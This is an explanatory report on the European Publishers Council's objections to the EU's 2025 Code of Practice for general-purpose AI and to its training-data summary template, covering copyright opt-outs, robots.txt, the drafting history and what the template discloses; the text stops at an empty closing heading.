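# The European Publishers Council's criticism of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and its training-data template

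## What the AI Act requires of AI companies, and what publishers wanted from it

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) and a form on which those companies must summarise their training data. The European Publishers Council (EPC) and a coalition of other organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected both the same month because, Knowledgespeak reported, they believed the texts failed to address concerns they had raised throughout the drafting.

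The European Publishers Council (EPC) is a group of chairmen and chief executives of large European media companies. By its own description, their businesses include news media, television, radio, digital marketplaces, journals, e-learning, databases and books. It started in Amsterdam in January 1991, according to UIA, which publishes a yearbook of international organisations. Members review proposed EU laws that affect the press, agree on a position and take it to politicians and officials. The EPC says it is "not a trade association", since the company heads are themselves the members. By its own count it has lobbied on more than 250 proposals, and LobbyFacts' *European Publishers Council (EPC)*, which republishes data from the EU's register of lobbyists, lists 42 meetings with the Commission. The EPC's stated values include "light-touch law-making" for the media and the freedom to manage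 its members' intellectual property. On AI, it has plainly given more weight to intellectual property, and wants detailed, enforceable rules for the AI industry.

### The copyright exception, seen from one newspaper's website

An AI company that wants to train a model on articles from a newspaper's open website can collect them with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and stores what it finds. Storing an article means copying it, and under EU law copying normally requires the consent of the rightsholder, the person or company that owns the copyright or a related right in the work.

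Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works without consent for text and data mining (TDM). The directive defines TDM broadly as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* points out that the exception is open to any user for any purpose, including commercial ones. The company may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires. The exception also applies only to lawfully accessible works, so it does not protect a company whose crawler gets round the newspaper's paywall.

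The newspaper can also opt out of the exception. Under Article 4(3), as reproduced in IPPT's *Article 4*, the exception applies only if the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Lawyers call this opt-out a rights reservation. The best-known way to express one is robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists the pages that named crawlers should not visit. Once the newspaper has validly opted out, a company can no longer rely on the exception to copy its articles for training and must obtain a licence.

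In practice, robots.txt is only a request and blocks nothing by itself; Fortune (2025) called it "venerable but frequently ignored". Using it can also hurt the publisher badly. The European Publishers Council (EPC) explained in a submission to the UK competition authority, *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Google’s General Search and Search Advertising services* (2025), that Google uses one crawler both for ordinary search and for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. A newspaper that blocks this crawler to stay out of the summaries also damages its place in the search results and loses readers to competitors that don't block it. The EPC also objected on principle that blocking makes the publisher do the work, when the AI company should be asking for a licence.

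Copyright reservations also pose a difficulty for AI companies. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) note that robots.txt was never designed to express these reservations and that rightsholders have not agreed on a replacement; one researcher listed six other standards. There was still no agreement in October 2026, when Creative Commons, in *Key Issues* (2026), its notes for a Commission consultation, complained of both "no agreed standard" and disregard for the tools that exist.

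The Court of Justice of the EU has yet to decide whether training a model counts as text and data mining. Legislators wrote the exception for text and data mining in 2019, before the present generation of chatbots. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General, whose job is to propose rulings to the Court's judges, said that the exception generally allows training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, and *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) warns that some of his views on matters not needed to decide the case, including training, are provisional. If the judges follow him, the opt-out becomes the main legal protection that an openly readable newspaper has against training, and its usefulness will depend heavily on whether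 the newspaper can tell if anyone has obeyed it.

A newspaper usually cannot tell whether an AI company trained a model on its articles. Its server records may show that a crawler visited, but a visit does not prove training, and the records will not identify a crawler that used a false name or a company that got the articles from somebody else's dataset. Only the AI company knows what went into the model. This makes it hard for the newspaper to sell a licence, because it cannot say which articles the company has used or for which models, and a company that already has copies has little reason to pay for them unless it expects someone to find out. The newspaper also cannot easily sue, since a claimant normally has to show that the defendant copied its work.

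In the case before Szpunar, for example, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google in Budapest and alleged, among other things, that Google had trained its Gemini models on the portals' articles. Szpunar found nothing to support this assumption and advised the Court to leave the questions about training unanswered as hypothetical. He also reasoned that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' special right covers, so the questions might have failed even with better evidence. French publishers learned more because a regulator investigated. As the European Publishers Council recounts, the French competition authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024 for breaking commitments to negotiate with the press in good faith, including by using publishers' content to train and run its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, without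 telling them.

Information alone would not solve all of publishers' problems. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects that Szpunar's opinion assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, which no competition authority has found. But publishers are in an even weaker position if they do not know what they are bargaining over.

### Two duties and an awkward recital

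The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. Article 53(1) lists the obligations of every "provider", a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Two of these obligations concern copyright, and both have applied since 2 August 2025 (Clifford Chance, *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers*, 2025).

Point (c) of *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law. In particular, they must identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the copyright directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". According to *Recital 106* of the Act, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe by training under laxer laws elsewhere. Point (d) requires providers to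 publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from these two duties.

Point (d) matters to publishers because the summary is the one document about training data that the Act obliges a provider to show to the newspaper in the example. Point (c) does not oblige a provider to publish its copyright policy. The technical documentation that Article 53 also requires goes to the authorities on request and to companies that build the model into their own products, and confidentiality rules cover what the authorities obtain.

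*How to train your GPAI model*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that the Act does not define how much detail is sufficient. The closest it comes is recital 107, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the reading of the Act's articles but impose no duties themselves. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reprints it. Under the recital, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, "to exercise and enforce their rights". It should also take account of trade secrets and be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main data collections that went into the model and giving a narrative account of the other sources.

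Publishers emphasise the aim of the summary, while AI companies emphasise its limits. Developers have often argued that the make-up of their training data is a trade secret. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that trade secrecy can't justify withholding everything, because the summary has to contain whatever people need to exercise their rights. The Act probably doesn't require companies to list every work they used, since a recital gives "main data collections" as its example. But the aim still applies, and a summary that only names a dataset scraped from millions of websites doesn't tell a newspaper whether its own site was included. The Act left whoever wrote the template to decide how much detail to require between these two extremes.

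### The Code, the Guidelines and the Template

Three documents published in July 2025 added detail to the Act's general wording. Press reports and statements often treat them as one, although they differ considerably in legal force.

| Document | Author | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the Commission chose | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary. A provider that signs can use it to show that it complies with Article 53 |
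| Guidelines | The Commission | 18 July 2025 | The Commission's own reading of the Act, which does not bind the courts |
| Template | The Commission | 24 July 2025 | Mandatory for every provider's public summary |

The Code's copyright provisions concern point (c), the duty to have a copyright policy. A provider that refuses to sign must still meet that duty and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so. The Guidelines, the least important of the three documents for publishers, explain which models and companies the rules cover, including when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The Template implements point (d), and providers must fill it in whether or not they sign the Code. None of these documents can amend the copyright directive, so a company that copies a newspaper's articles against a valid opt-out can still be held liable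 for infringement, whatever it has signed, if the newspaper can prove it.

### The drafting, from September 2024

The Code and the Template grew out of the same consultation, which the AI Office held from 30 July to 18 September 2024. The European Commission counted more than 430 responses. Accounts differ on when drafting began. Marcelin and Apraxine say July, but Kroet writes in *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* that the Commission gave the experts the task in September, with a text due in April 2025. The July date probably refers to when the consultation opened. Nearly 1,400 participants joined the first round, and the experts had produced two drafts by the end of December.

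On 27 November 2024 the European Publishers Council (EPC) completed a standard for "responsible crawlers", which it wanted the Code to include as part of each company's copyright policy. It later attached the standard to its UK submission. Every crawler would carry a consistent name traceable to its owner and link to a statement of what the company would do with the content and how long it would keep it. Companies would have to use separate crawlers for search and for training, which would address the complaint about Google, and register each one in a public database. The EPC also wanted breaches of the standard to count as copyright infringement, but a voluntary code cannot do this because only legislation can settle what infringes copyright.

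On 27 January 2025, fifteen rightsholder organisations, including the EPC, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, to object to the second draft of the code and the proposed template. *Standing Together for Fair AI*, the EPC's own account of the letter, lists four objections. The draft committed providers only to "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure they had lawful access to works. It favoured robots.txt for opting out. It suggested that copyright duties might be relaxed for small companies. The templateAsked for too little detail for rightsholders to enforce their rights. The coalition wanted a clear duty of lawful access, freedom to choose how to opt out, the same standards for companies of every size, and comprehensive summaries of training data.

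The directive's wording supported the letter's first two points. Article 4 covers lawfully accessible works and makes no exception for companies that tried their best, and it gives "machine-readable means" as an example without naming any protocol. The main danger was that a company could satisfy the Code while falling short of the directive, leaving publishers to take it to court without evidence. According to Kroet, officials involved in the drafting said the rules had to stay abstract so that they would work for everything from music to text.

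A third draft followed in March 2025 and drew the EPC's most detailed criticism. After a joint statement against the Code, the European cultural organisations behind it also set up a task force and a public campaign, "Stay True to the Act". According to EVA, an artists' organisation that helped to develop the campaign, it asked for transparency, copyright protection, and a balance between the interests of AI companies and those of creators. The campaign opened on 20 May 2025, the day two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, hosted a meeting there. Publishers Weekly reported speeches by Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, by book publishers from France and Spain, and by Christian van Thillo, executive chairman of the Belgian media group DPG Media, who accused the big technology companies of building empires by ignoring copyright and privacy rules and of now doing the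 same with AI.

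## The final Code of Practice and the statement of 30 July 2025

The third draft of the Code came out on 11 March 2025, and the European Publishers Council rejected it on 28 March in *EPC submits its response to the Third Draft of the AI Code* (2025). The final version followed on 10 July, two months late. Slaughter and May, in *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of finding copyright terms acceptable to both AI developers and the creative industries.

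### The EPC's objections to the third draft

The EPC complained that the draft reduced copyright compliance to mere "reasonable efforts". The copyright section of *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) used that phrase for avoiding pirate sites, checking data that others had scraped, and stopping models from reproducing works they had memorised. It asked for "best efforts" on opt-outs other than robots.txt. But the promises to respect paywalls and obey robots.txt were unqualified, so the EPC's description was too broad. Its criticism was more justified for the other opt-outs, because the legal duty to respect them is absolute, as Slaughter and May noted in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*.

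The EPC also objected that the draft ignored ways of collecting data other than web crawling. Under one measure, however, a company that trained on a dataset scraped by someone else would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler had obeyed robots.txt. The company would not have to check individual works, and the measure did not cover material collected without a crawler, such as scanned books.

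The EPC called robots.txt "unfit for purpose". It said that AI bots bypassing robots.txt grew by more than 40% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, and that unidentified bots scraped roughly as much as identified AI bots in the fourth quarter. The EPC cited no source for either figure, but both probably come from the TollBit report it recommended at the end of its statement. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells publishers tools for charging AI crawlers. The growth rate doesn't show how common evasion was, because the EPC gave no starting level. The second figure is a bigger problem for the Code, because a promise to obey robots.txt is of little use against bots that nobody can identify.

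The EPC was wrong to say that the draft focused "solely" on robots.txt, because the draft also contained a "best efforts" clause. In a more exact joint statement, published by the academic publishers' association STM, the EPC and its co-signers objected that robots.txt was the only method companies were required to recognise, while others were "ignored or treated as optional".

Another objection was that the drafters had declined to recognise opt-outs written in ordinary language, such as a sentence in a newspaper's terms of use. The law on this is unsettled. Morgan Lewis, in *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025), pointed to a German court that had read "machine-readable" to include ordinary language, but this was a first-instance view in a case that later went to appeal. The EPC's argument gets stronger as language models improve, since a company whose product can summarise a contract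 should be able to detect a one-sentence opt-out. However, interpreting the terms of millions of websites costs companies far more than checking one small file on each.

The EPC also criticised the draft for not obliging companies to publish how they respected opt-outs, and for limits on transparency that it blamed on a misuse of trade secrecy. It found no meaningful duty to get permission from rightsholders, either directly or through collective management organisations, which license works for many owners at once. It warned that publishers would fall back on technical blocks and lawsuits. On permission, the EPC was asking for more than the AI Act provides, because Article 53(1)(c) creates no duty to license beyond the one that already follows from a valid opt-out under the copyright directive.

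The EPC concluded, "No Code would be better than one that legitimises non-compliance." The Act's duties apply with or without a Code, so if the project had collapsed, publishers would have kept their legal rights and lost only the companies' specific promises. Whether publishers would have been better off depends on how much those promises are worth, and on whether regulators and business customers come to treat a company's signature as proof that its model is lawful.

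### What signatories promise

The final chapter addresses the second of these worries at the start. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) states that signing "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights". Signatories remain responsible for checking that their policy satisfies each member state's law before they copy anything there. The rest of the chapter sets out a single commitment to keep and apply a copyright policy, and five measures that detail it.

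Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to set out its policy in one document, keep it up to date and make people within the company responsible for it. The Code encourages but does not require the signatory to publish a summary of the policy.

**Measure 1.2** covers lawful access. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls or other effective technical barriers when they crawl the web. They also promise to exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The second promise drops the March draft's "reasonable efforts" qualifier, but it does not cover pirate sites on which no authority has ruled.

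Measure 1.3 deals with opt-outs and matters most to publishers. Signatories must use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They must also comply with other machine-readable protocols, and the final text drops "best efforts" from this requirement too. A protocol qualifies only if a European or international standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in discussions that the EU would arrange. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and how they respect opt-outs, and let rightsholders receive automatic notice of changes. The Code only encourages signatories that run a search engine to ensure that opting out of training does not directly harm a site's indexing in search, so Google can sign without any obligation to separate training opt-outs from search indexing.

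Under **Measure 1.4**, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation. The March draft had covered only models that infringed "repeatedly".

Measure 1.5 requires signatories to give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain electronically. The March draft required only that they provide this channel. The final Code also requires them to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. Rightsholders can complain only about breaches of the Code, and the signatory itself judges each complaint.

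The final text was also weaker than the March draft in places. The measures on access and opt-outs are now meant to "help ensure" compliance rather than "ensure" it. Signatories need to follow a new version of robots.txt only if the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains the standard, shows that AI companies and publishers can both implement it. The EPC had wanted wider duties on data scraped by others, but the drafters deleted that measure and left only a reminder that copyright law still applies to such data. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), every group involved had criticised the measure.

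| The EPC's objection in March | The final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable efforts" as the standard | Firm promises on pirate sites and recognised opt-outs; "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards for outputs | Met, except for outputs |
| Narrow focus on web crawling | No measure on data from other sources | Left standing, and worse than in March |
| Reliance on robots.txt | Firm promise to follow other protocols, once standardised or generally agreed | Partly met |
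| No recognition of opt-outs in ordinary language | Rightsholders keep whatever right they have to use them; signatories do not promise to follow them | Left standing |
| No transparency about respect for opt-outs | Companies must publish their crawler and opt-out practices, but not their copyright policy | Partly met |
| No duty to seek licences | None; a recital acknowledges that copyright rests on prior consent unless an exception applies | Left standing |

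Although COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, it reached a similar verdict on opt-outs. It had argued alongside rightsholders that companies should commit fully to every standardised protocol, and it recounts that the chair long resisted this because robots.txt was then the only international standard. It welcomed the change in the final text. The final Measure 1.3 also makes publishing crawler information part of the commitment, whereas the third draft gave it only as an example, so COMMUNIA was mistaken to claim that the drafters had left out "all public disclosure commitments". It is right that companies can keep their copyright policies private.

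The drafting therefore somewhat improved the promises made to newspapers that opt out through robots.txt. A newspaper that relies on its terms of use, or whose articles reach a company through someone else's dataset, must still depend on the directive and the courts.

### The joint statement

On 30 July the coalition of rightsholders (2025) criticised the Code, the Guidelines and the Template together. It said the Commission had "largely ignored" the people the rules were meant to protect, and that only AI companies that "continuously infringe" copyright had benefited. It denied that the Code struck a fair and workable balance or that the Template would provide enough transparency, and said that claiming otherwise betrayed the Act's objectives. It also objected to the drafting process and asked the Commission to revisit the whole package.

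The coalition did not mention any specific measure in the Code, so its charges are hard to check. "Largely ignored" is an exaggeration when applied to the copyright chapter, since the drafters had made concessions on about half of the EPC's March objections. The coalition also slightly misstated the law by quoting the aim of helping rightsholders "to exercise and enforce their rights" as the purpose of both copyright duties in Article 53. Recital 107 applies those words to the public summary of training data, not to the copyright policy that the Code covers.

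To show what was at stake, the coalition wrote that the cultural and creative sectors and "copyright intensive industries" contribute nearly 7% of EU GDP, employ nearly 17 million professionals, and contribute more than the European pharmaceutical, automobile or high-tech industries. It gave no source or definition. The total must cover far more than the press, and the size of an industry does not measure the harm AI does to it.

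The list attached to the statement has 40 entries, though PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported 39 signatories. The entries are easy to miscount because two bodies use the abbreviation EPC (the publishers and the European Producers Club) and two use EMMA (for magazine publishers and for music managers). PPC Land also reported that the EPC had led the signatories, but the coalition did not name a leader, and the EPC wrote in its own announcement, *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders regarding the AI Act* (2025), that it "joins" the others.

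The other co-signers include newspaper and book publishers, news agencies, record companies, film producers, collective management organisations, and unions or associations of journalists, actors, musicians, translators and illustrators. Many of these groups normally bargain against each other, as journalists do with publishers. That probably helps explain why they agreed on a general protest and left the detail to documents such as the EPC's March response.

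### The complaint from the other side

CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, had complained three weeks earlier that the copyright section "has worsened" for AI companies. Its *AI Act* (2025) lists three "new disproportionate measures": complaint handling, "specific requirements for search engines" and vague processes for developing new opt-outs. All three had already appeared in some form in March, and signatories are encouraged, but not required, to follow the search-engine provision. CCIA's objection to the opt-out measure was stronger, because once the drafters removed "best efforts", companies were committing to follow protocols that nobody had yet chosen.

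Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who had hosted the creators' meeting in May, said in a statement to the IAPP that "Model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code" (quoted in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). He also counted copyright protections among the gains in the final draft.

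The Brussels think tank Bruegel, in *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), agreed with publishers that the rules had weakened copyright enforcement, but did not consider this a bad thing. It said a "subtle weakening" had made it possible for most major developers to sign the Code, and that vague wording left the AI Office plenty of room for interpretation. Its main example of the weakening, a limit on which scraped websites companies must list, comes from the Template, not the Code.

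Bruegel's deeper objection is to licensing itself. An AI developer would have to negotiate with millions of website owners, and for a small site the cost of a deal could exceed the fee. Bruegel would allow models to be trained on everything that is lawfully accessible and regulate only their output. The objection is serious for small websites but applies less well to the EPC's members, since a large media group has enough articles to make a negotiation worthwhile. Bruegel also noted a gap that matters to news publishers, which is that the Code covers training data while AI products increasingly fetch articles when a user asks a question.

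### Outputs and complaints in practice

The Code does not specify which safeguards against infringing outputs are "appropriate". In March 2026 the signatories discussed infringing outputs and complaints at the second meeting of their taskforce, which the Commission convenes. They compared early practices for reducing the risk of such outputs when choosing data, training models and deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions*. The fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered transparency about crawling and opt-outs, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

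Such exchanges may improve what companies do, but they give publishers no standard to hold a signatory to. In *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promised a study of how technology can prevent, detect and remove infringing AI-generated content, and said the results would help put the Code's measures on outputs into practice. It also said it intends to update the Code in light of experience.

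### The search for an agreed opt-out

The promise to follow opt-outs other than robots.txt required a list of protocols, so the Commission set out to produce one. Its consultation ran from 1 December 2025 to an extended deadline of 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. In the consultation text, reproduced in Open Future's response (2026), the Commission said it would compile a "first list" from the answers and a 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office. Workshops would follow, and the Commission would review the published list at least every two years, as SCL explained in *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

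Some of the candidates, such as robots.txt and TDMRep, which French publishers developed, attach the opt-out to a place on the web. Others, such as IPTC metadata for photographs, put it inside the file. If somebody copies a newspaper's photograph to a blog, the newspaper's robots.txt does not apply there, but the metadata may still be in the file. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a fragmented field in which several of these systems use their own vocabularies.

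CEPIC, which represents picture agencies and co-signed the July statement, reports in *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) that the first workshop took place on 2 June 2026 and that the Commission had published a summary by 10 June. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* says that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed "strong disagreement between rightsholders". In its own feedback, CEPIC pressed for recognition of IPTC metadata alongside the shortlisted protocols.

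AI companies objected for different reasons. Boniface de Champris, the CCIA policy manager who had criticised the Code in 2025, argues in *Copyright & AI* (2026) that none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose. Websites routinely strip metadata from files, anyone can alter it, and it cannot reliably show who owns a work. TDMRep came out of a community group at the web standards body W3C and is not a formal standard. De Champris also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. The Commission had hoped for agreement after two workshops, but it delayed the second because of disagreement at the first, and in September 2026 there was still no list. Signatories had promised to follow other protocols, but without a list they were left for most purposes with robots.txt, much as the EPC had complained in March 2025.

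A study ordered by the Commission supports part of that complaint. It found existing opt-outs fragmented, unevenly implemented and often "insufficiently effective in practice", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. The study favours an EU registry based on digital fingerprints, which are codes computed from the content of a work. Software could use them to recognise a copied photograph or article even after someone had renamed the file or removed its metadata. The registry would not settle who owns a work or sell licences, and companies would still have to check the registry.

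At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a signal that lets a website refuse AI training by all crawlers at once with a few lines in robots.txt. At present, a newspaper has to add each new crawler to that file by name. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that the proposal is one person's submission to the IETF and has no official status there, so the Code probably does not oblige signatories to follow it yet. But all four companies have committed to following it by 2027, which could make it the standard in practice. It offers no matching signal for search and does not cover articles that an AI product retrieves to answer a question, so it does not help a newspaper that wants to appear in Google's search results but stay out of its AI summaries.

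## The training-data template: what it discloses and what it leaves out

Publishers also need to find out whether AI companies obeyed their opt-outs, and the Template is supposed to help them. Every provider must fill it in and publish the result, known as the Summary. In a passage reprinted in the European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025), the July coalition denied that the Template would give "sufficient transparency about the majority of copyright works" used in training, but did not explain what would be sufficient. Under recital 107, one aim of the Summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so a fair test is whether a newspaper can tell from a company's Summary that the company trained on its articles.

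### What companies must disclose

The form has three parts. In the first, a company identifies itself and its model and indicates roughly how much text, imagery, audio and video it used, choosing from very broad ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Maynard compared 11 Summaries in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and found that SmolLM3, a small open model, fell into the same top range as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

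The second part covers the sources of the data. How much a company must disclose depends on where it got the material.

| Source | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets (free, downloadable collections compiled by others) | Name and link for each dataset that exceeds 3% of the public data of its kind (text, images, audio or video); a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any licences, and for which kinds of content |
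| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites scraped by the company or on its behalf | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers; dates of collection; types of content; the top 10% of domains by size of content (for small and medium-sized firms, 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower) |
| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
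| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |
| Anything else, such as material the company digitised itself | A description in words |

In the third part, companies describe how they respected opt-outs, including which protocols they or their dataset suppliers honoured. This partly answers the EPC's March 2025 complaint that companies would not have to explain how they treat opt-outs.

The 3% threshold lets companies leave very large datasets unnamed. No more than 33 datasets can each exceed 3% of a total, and one huge collection can put all the others below the threshold. If a company used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would not have to name a dataset of 200 million news articles averaging 1,000 tokens each, because that dataset would be only 2% of the total.

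Companies name Common Crawl more often than any other collection. It is a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation gathers and regularly updates. The Template counts its snapshots as public datasets and expressly excludes them from the section on scraping. A company that trains a model on a newspaper's articles from Common Crawl therefore names the archive and lists no domains, whereas one that collects the same pages with its own crawler must list the largest domains.

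A dataset's name can still be useful to a newspaper. Anyone can search Common Crawl for a website and see which of its pages are there, which a list of domains wouldn't show. But the newspaper needs to know which snapshot the company used. Companies also filter the archive before training, so finding an article there shows only that the company could have used it.

The mandatory sections also leave out material that an AI product retrieves while answering a question, unless the model learns from it. Companies may disclose this material voluntarily. The European Commission reasoned that Article 53 mentions only "training", but it acknowledged in a footnote that retrieved material may significantly influence a model's answers and matter to rightsholders. This is a large omission for news publishers, since people who get an answer built from today's articles may not visit the newspapers that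 published them.

### Which newspapers would appear

A large company that scrapes 5 million domains with its own crawler and trains on text from all of them must list the top 10%, or 500,000. A national newspaper with decades of articles online would very probably be on that list, but a regional paper whose site ranks 600,000th would not, even if the company had copied every article it ever published. A small firm must list 5% of its domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so if it scraped the same 5 million it would list 1,000 rather than 250,000. The 1,000 limit applies to any small firm that scrapes more than 20,000 domains.

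Most of the text may nevertheless come from listed domains, because the company ranks them by how much content it took. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, a post about an early proposal for the form, gives figures for FineWeb, a 2024 training dataset with pages from 4 million domains. The top 100 domains account for 5% of the pages, the top 1,000 for 13% and the top 10,000 for 28%. A large company that had scraped this collection itself would have to list 400,000 domains. The figures stop at 10,000, but the share roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in domains, so 400,000 would probably cover more than half of the pages. A small firm's 1,000 domains would cover about 13%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they are based on page counts, whereas the Template goes by the size of the content.

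Given these numbers, the coalition's claim about "the majority" is doubtful for material that a large company scrapes itself, if naming a website counts as transparency about the works on it. The claim holds for small firms and for anything a company gets through Common Crawl. The EPC's members are large media groups, so they are more likely to be listed than the regional press.

A listed newspaper would gain valuable evidence, the company's public admission that it scraped the site and used the content for training. Like Company had no such evidence against Google in the case before Advocate General Szpunar. The newspaper would still not know which articles the company had used, how many, or when it had visited the site. The Summary gives one collection period for all websites, so a newspaper that opted out partway through that period could not tell whether the copying came before or after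 it opted out. An unlisted newspaper would learn nothing, because its absence is consistent with both heavy use and none.

Under the 10% rule, companies must rank domains "in a representative manner across all modalities", meaning text, images, audio and video. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) objects that this wording would allow a single combined ranking in which sites that supplied the most text crowd out those that supplied images. The Template also does not explain how to compare the size of an article with that of a video. Open Future had proposed a separate list for each kind of content, though with a lower threshold of the top 5% or 100,000 domains.

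### Trade secrets and the meaning of "summary"

The Commission defended these limits partly on the wording of the Act. Article 53 requires only a "summary", so in the Commission's view a list of individual works would go beyond the law. The AI Office also will not check work by work whether a company used particular content. The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, especially the exact mix of sources and the way companies select and process their data. It required little about licensed data because the rightsholders who signed the contracts already know about them. But a newspaper negotiating its first licence would also want to know who else has one, and the form does not disclose this. As Maynard observes, a company that trained mostly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that bought a single licensed dataset.

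The European Publishers Council had answered the argument about secrecy in March 2025, when it rejected the third draft of the Code. It wrote that unauthorised use of other people's content "cannot be considered confidential business information" and that rightsholders had an "overriding interest" in knowing whether, how and to what extent companies had used their work. It has not made this argument about the Template, but the same reasoning applies there.

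The first half of the argument assumes that the use was unauthorised. If the judges follow Szpunar and hold that the TDM exception covers training, a company may lawfully train on an open website that has not opted out, and its list of sources will contain many such sites. The second half is stronger because recital 107 names copyright holders among those the Summary should help. But the recital also requires "due account" to be taken of trade secrets, so the publishers' interest does not automatically override trade secrecy.

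Publishing the 90% of domains that the template leaves out seems unlikely to give away any secrets. It would not reveal how a company filtered the pages or how heavily it weighted them. The company already has the complete list, because it has to rank all its domains to identify the top 10%. The best argument for secrecy is that the list may include small specialist sites that competitors have overlooked. That might justify withholding some names from the public, but it hardly justifies refusing to tell a newspaper whether its own website is on the list.

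The Commission partly conceded this. It recommends that companies, acting in good faith, tell rightsholders on request whether they have scraped a domain missing from the list and used its content for training. The regional paper in 600,000th place could therefore ask the company, but the company may decline and has no deadline for replying. The recommendation also concerns domains that the company itself scraped, so it does not clearly cover articles that came from Common Crawl. A newspaper that gets no answer would need enough of a case to sue for infringement before a court could order disclosure under the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights.

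News Media Europe, a separate association of news publishers, made more specific demands than the July coalition. Its statement on the Template, which it called a "smokescreen", asked for all scraped domains, an itemised account of licensed and unlicensed datasets, a binding right to an answer with deadlines and penalties, and clear consequences for companies that do not comply in good faith. The binding right would probably help small publishers most. It would also fit the word "summary" better than a list of millions of domains, because the company would disclose only one domain to its owner. But it might need new legislation, because Article 53 requires companies to publish a summary and does not mention individual requests.

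News Media Europe also wrote that companies could avoid disclosure entirely by invoking trade secrets, and the European Federation of Journalists made much the same complaint. This is incorrect, because the template has no general option to leave a field blank for secrecy. The closest thing to one is the rule that companies need to name private datasets only if the datasets are publicly known. The Commission took trade secrets into account when it decided how much each field would require.

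Book authors have a different problem, because a novel rarely has its own website. The European Writers' Council's *EWC'S Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025) objects that companies do not have to document individual titles, and concludes that the Template "actively prevents" authors from enforcing their rights in individual works. The objection is accurate, but the conclusion goes too far. Authors lack the evidence they need to use their legal remedies, but the Template does not remove any remedy they had before.

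The European Commission's *General FAQ* promised rightsholders "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets", although the form requires only a general description of most private ones. It also promised that rightsholders would be better able to judge how far companies had respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining, but that depends on what companies have written.

### What companies have published

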